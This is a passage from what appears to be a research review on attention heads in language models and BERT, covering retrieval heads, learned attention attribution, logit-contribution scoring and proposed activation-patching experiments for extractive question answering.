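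*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites research describing two ways a model can attend to a passage without using it. Attention heads may fail to retain the information they attended to, or feed-forward layers may overwrite that information with knowledge from training. The second possibility is consistent with feed-forward layers being more important for memory. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found a similar division in models that answer questions about images, where attention favoured the image and feed-forward layers favoured stored knowledge.

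But a head's role may not be fixed. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) distinguished "memory heads" from "in-context heads" and changed some answers by scaling a single head. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which such heads switched roles when the conflict between passage and memory changed slightly. A head that supplies answers from short artificial passages might therefore do something else on real documents.

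### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, had earlier selected heads by where they attend. The researchers hid one sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asked the model about it. A head gets credit for a needle token if its largest attention weight is on that token when the model writes the same token. The head's retrieval score is the fraction of needle tokens it gets credit for.

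Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered every tested model's score on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads did much less damage. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads reduced a Mistral model's F1 by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two reported cases. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) also compared masking retrieval heads with masking random heads, using newer models, and found that masking retrieval heads eliminated recall in OLMo but only reduced it in Qwen.

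Unlike Basu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that when the model made up an answer instead of using the text, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the attention sink. Attention therefore did indicate that the model wasn't using the passage. The results may differ because Basu and colleagues' passages were about the right subject and had an obvious gap for the answer, which gave the head somewhere relevant to attend. Attention on the sink may show that a model ignored the passage more reliably than attention on the answer shows that it used the passage.

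### Learning how much to trust each head

Instead of choosing heads one by one, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* gives every head a learned coefficient. The score of a source $s$, which can be a token or a sentence, is

$$w(s) = \sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total attention that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the head's coefficient. To train the coefficients, the method blocks attention to random halves of the text and records how the probability of the response changes. It does this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less time than one run.

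This comparison did include averaged attention. For Phi-3.5-mini, averaging did quite poorly, while the learned combination roughly matched methods that need at least 32 runs for every new answer. It also beat gradients. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself. Attention weights therefore contain useful information about what influences an answer, but averaging can obscure it.

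Unlike ExpNet, which was trained to pick the words that people mark, this method is trained on changes in the model's own output, so its scores are meant to be faithful. They may still fail on the Vinson Massif question. If the useful heads attend to the same sentence whether or not the model takes its answer from it, fixed coefficients will give that sentence a high score either way.

### What a head writes

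All these methods read where a head attends. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, also measure what it adds to the answer. For each attended position $j$, they compute

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\, u^{T} W_O v_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, $W_O v_j$ is what the head would add at full weight, and $u$ is the output vector for the correct answer token. Unlike the norms of Kobayashi and colleagues, this takes account of direction.

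In one illustration, the answer is "Yuki" and the relevant phrase in the text is "Eiffel Tower". One head gives the phrase a weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing towards "Yuki". Another gives it a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3, so a heat map of the weights would highlight the first head even though the second contributes more to the answer.

Their score for a head compares $\phi$ inside the relevant sentence with $\phi$ elsewhere. They then disabled the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B by replacing each head's query with an average query. The questions shared few words with the relevant sentence, so copying wasn't enough to answer them. The table shows ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer.

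| How they chose the heads | ROUGE-L after disabling 50 heads |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Retrieval score of Wu and colleagues | 0.292 |
| Attention to the relevant sentence, compared with the rest | 0.148 |
| Contribution to the answer, compared with the rest | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads left ROUGE-L at 0.358 or higher. Disabling the heads with the largest contributions left arithmetic and factual recall close to normal, which is further evidence that models use partly different heads to find answers in a passage and to recall them from memory.

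The contribution score wasn't always better than attention alone at finding important heads. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling 20 heads chosen by attention alone lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for heads chosen by contribution. Relying on a single head from such a ranking is also risky, because in Qwen3-8B only two of the ten heads with the highest contributions were also among the top ten by activation patching. Gema and colleagues therefore treat the heads as collectively important.

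The same distinction appears in models that process images. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that referred to one of several images. The attention of a single head picked the right image out of ten 79% to 84% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 75% for the best dedicated search model. They also ranked heads by how well a small trained network could identify the image from the head's output. Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads by attention were also in the top 100 by output. Removing heads that were on both lists did the most consistent damage.

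### What carries over to BERT

BERT can extract an answer without heads that copy it. A language model computes its next token at the last position, so an answer in the passage has to reach that position through attention, and some head will probably attend to it. BERT computes the start logit of "within" at "within" itself, so attention has to bring information about the question there. In an important head, the row for "within" might therefore have its largest weight at a question word or a neighbouring word. We have no strong reason to expect a BERT head that points to the answer as Vicuna's does.

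Basu and colleagues' prompts put the passage before the question, and their models can't attend to later tokens, so the passage's hidden states are the same whatever the question is. The model has to select the answer afterwards, by attending back to the passage. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that when answer options came after the passage, blocking their attention to it lowered accuracy by 26.8% on average. BERT, by contrast, lets the question and passage attend to each other in every layer, so it can spread the work of matching them over many more heads. This fits the finding that either of two large sets of heads could carry enough information between sentences to answer most SQuAD questions.

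BERT also can't answer "Seattle" if the word isn't in the passage. But memory could still affect its choice between two spans. If a passage says that the Space Needle is in New York and mentions Seattle in another sentence, a BERT model might choose "Seattle" because of what it learned in pre-training. Such passages would be a fairer test than a dash, because both answers would be available.

Activation patching would also work on BERT, with the start logits as the measured output. For the passage "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the kitchen.", the clean question could be "Where is Sandra?" and the corrupted one "Where is John?" If both names are single tokens, the two inputs line up position by position. One would copy a head's output at "kitchen" from the corrupted run into the clean run and record how far the start logit of "kitchen" falls relative to that of "garden".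 Repeating this for all 144 heads would show which ones bring information about the question to the answer. It would make sense to look at their attention maps only after this step.

The measure of Gema and colleagues also has a simple counterpart in BERT. Replacing $u$ with the start vector $S$ in the last layer gives an estimate of how much each attended token adds to the start logit through one head, and using the end vector $E$ gives the same estimate for the end logit. Both estimates would be rough, because BERT rescales the hidden state and applies a feed-forward layer between the last attention step and the logits.
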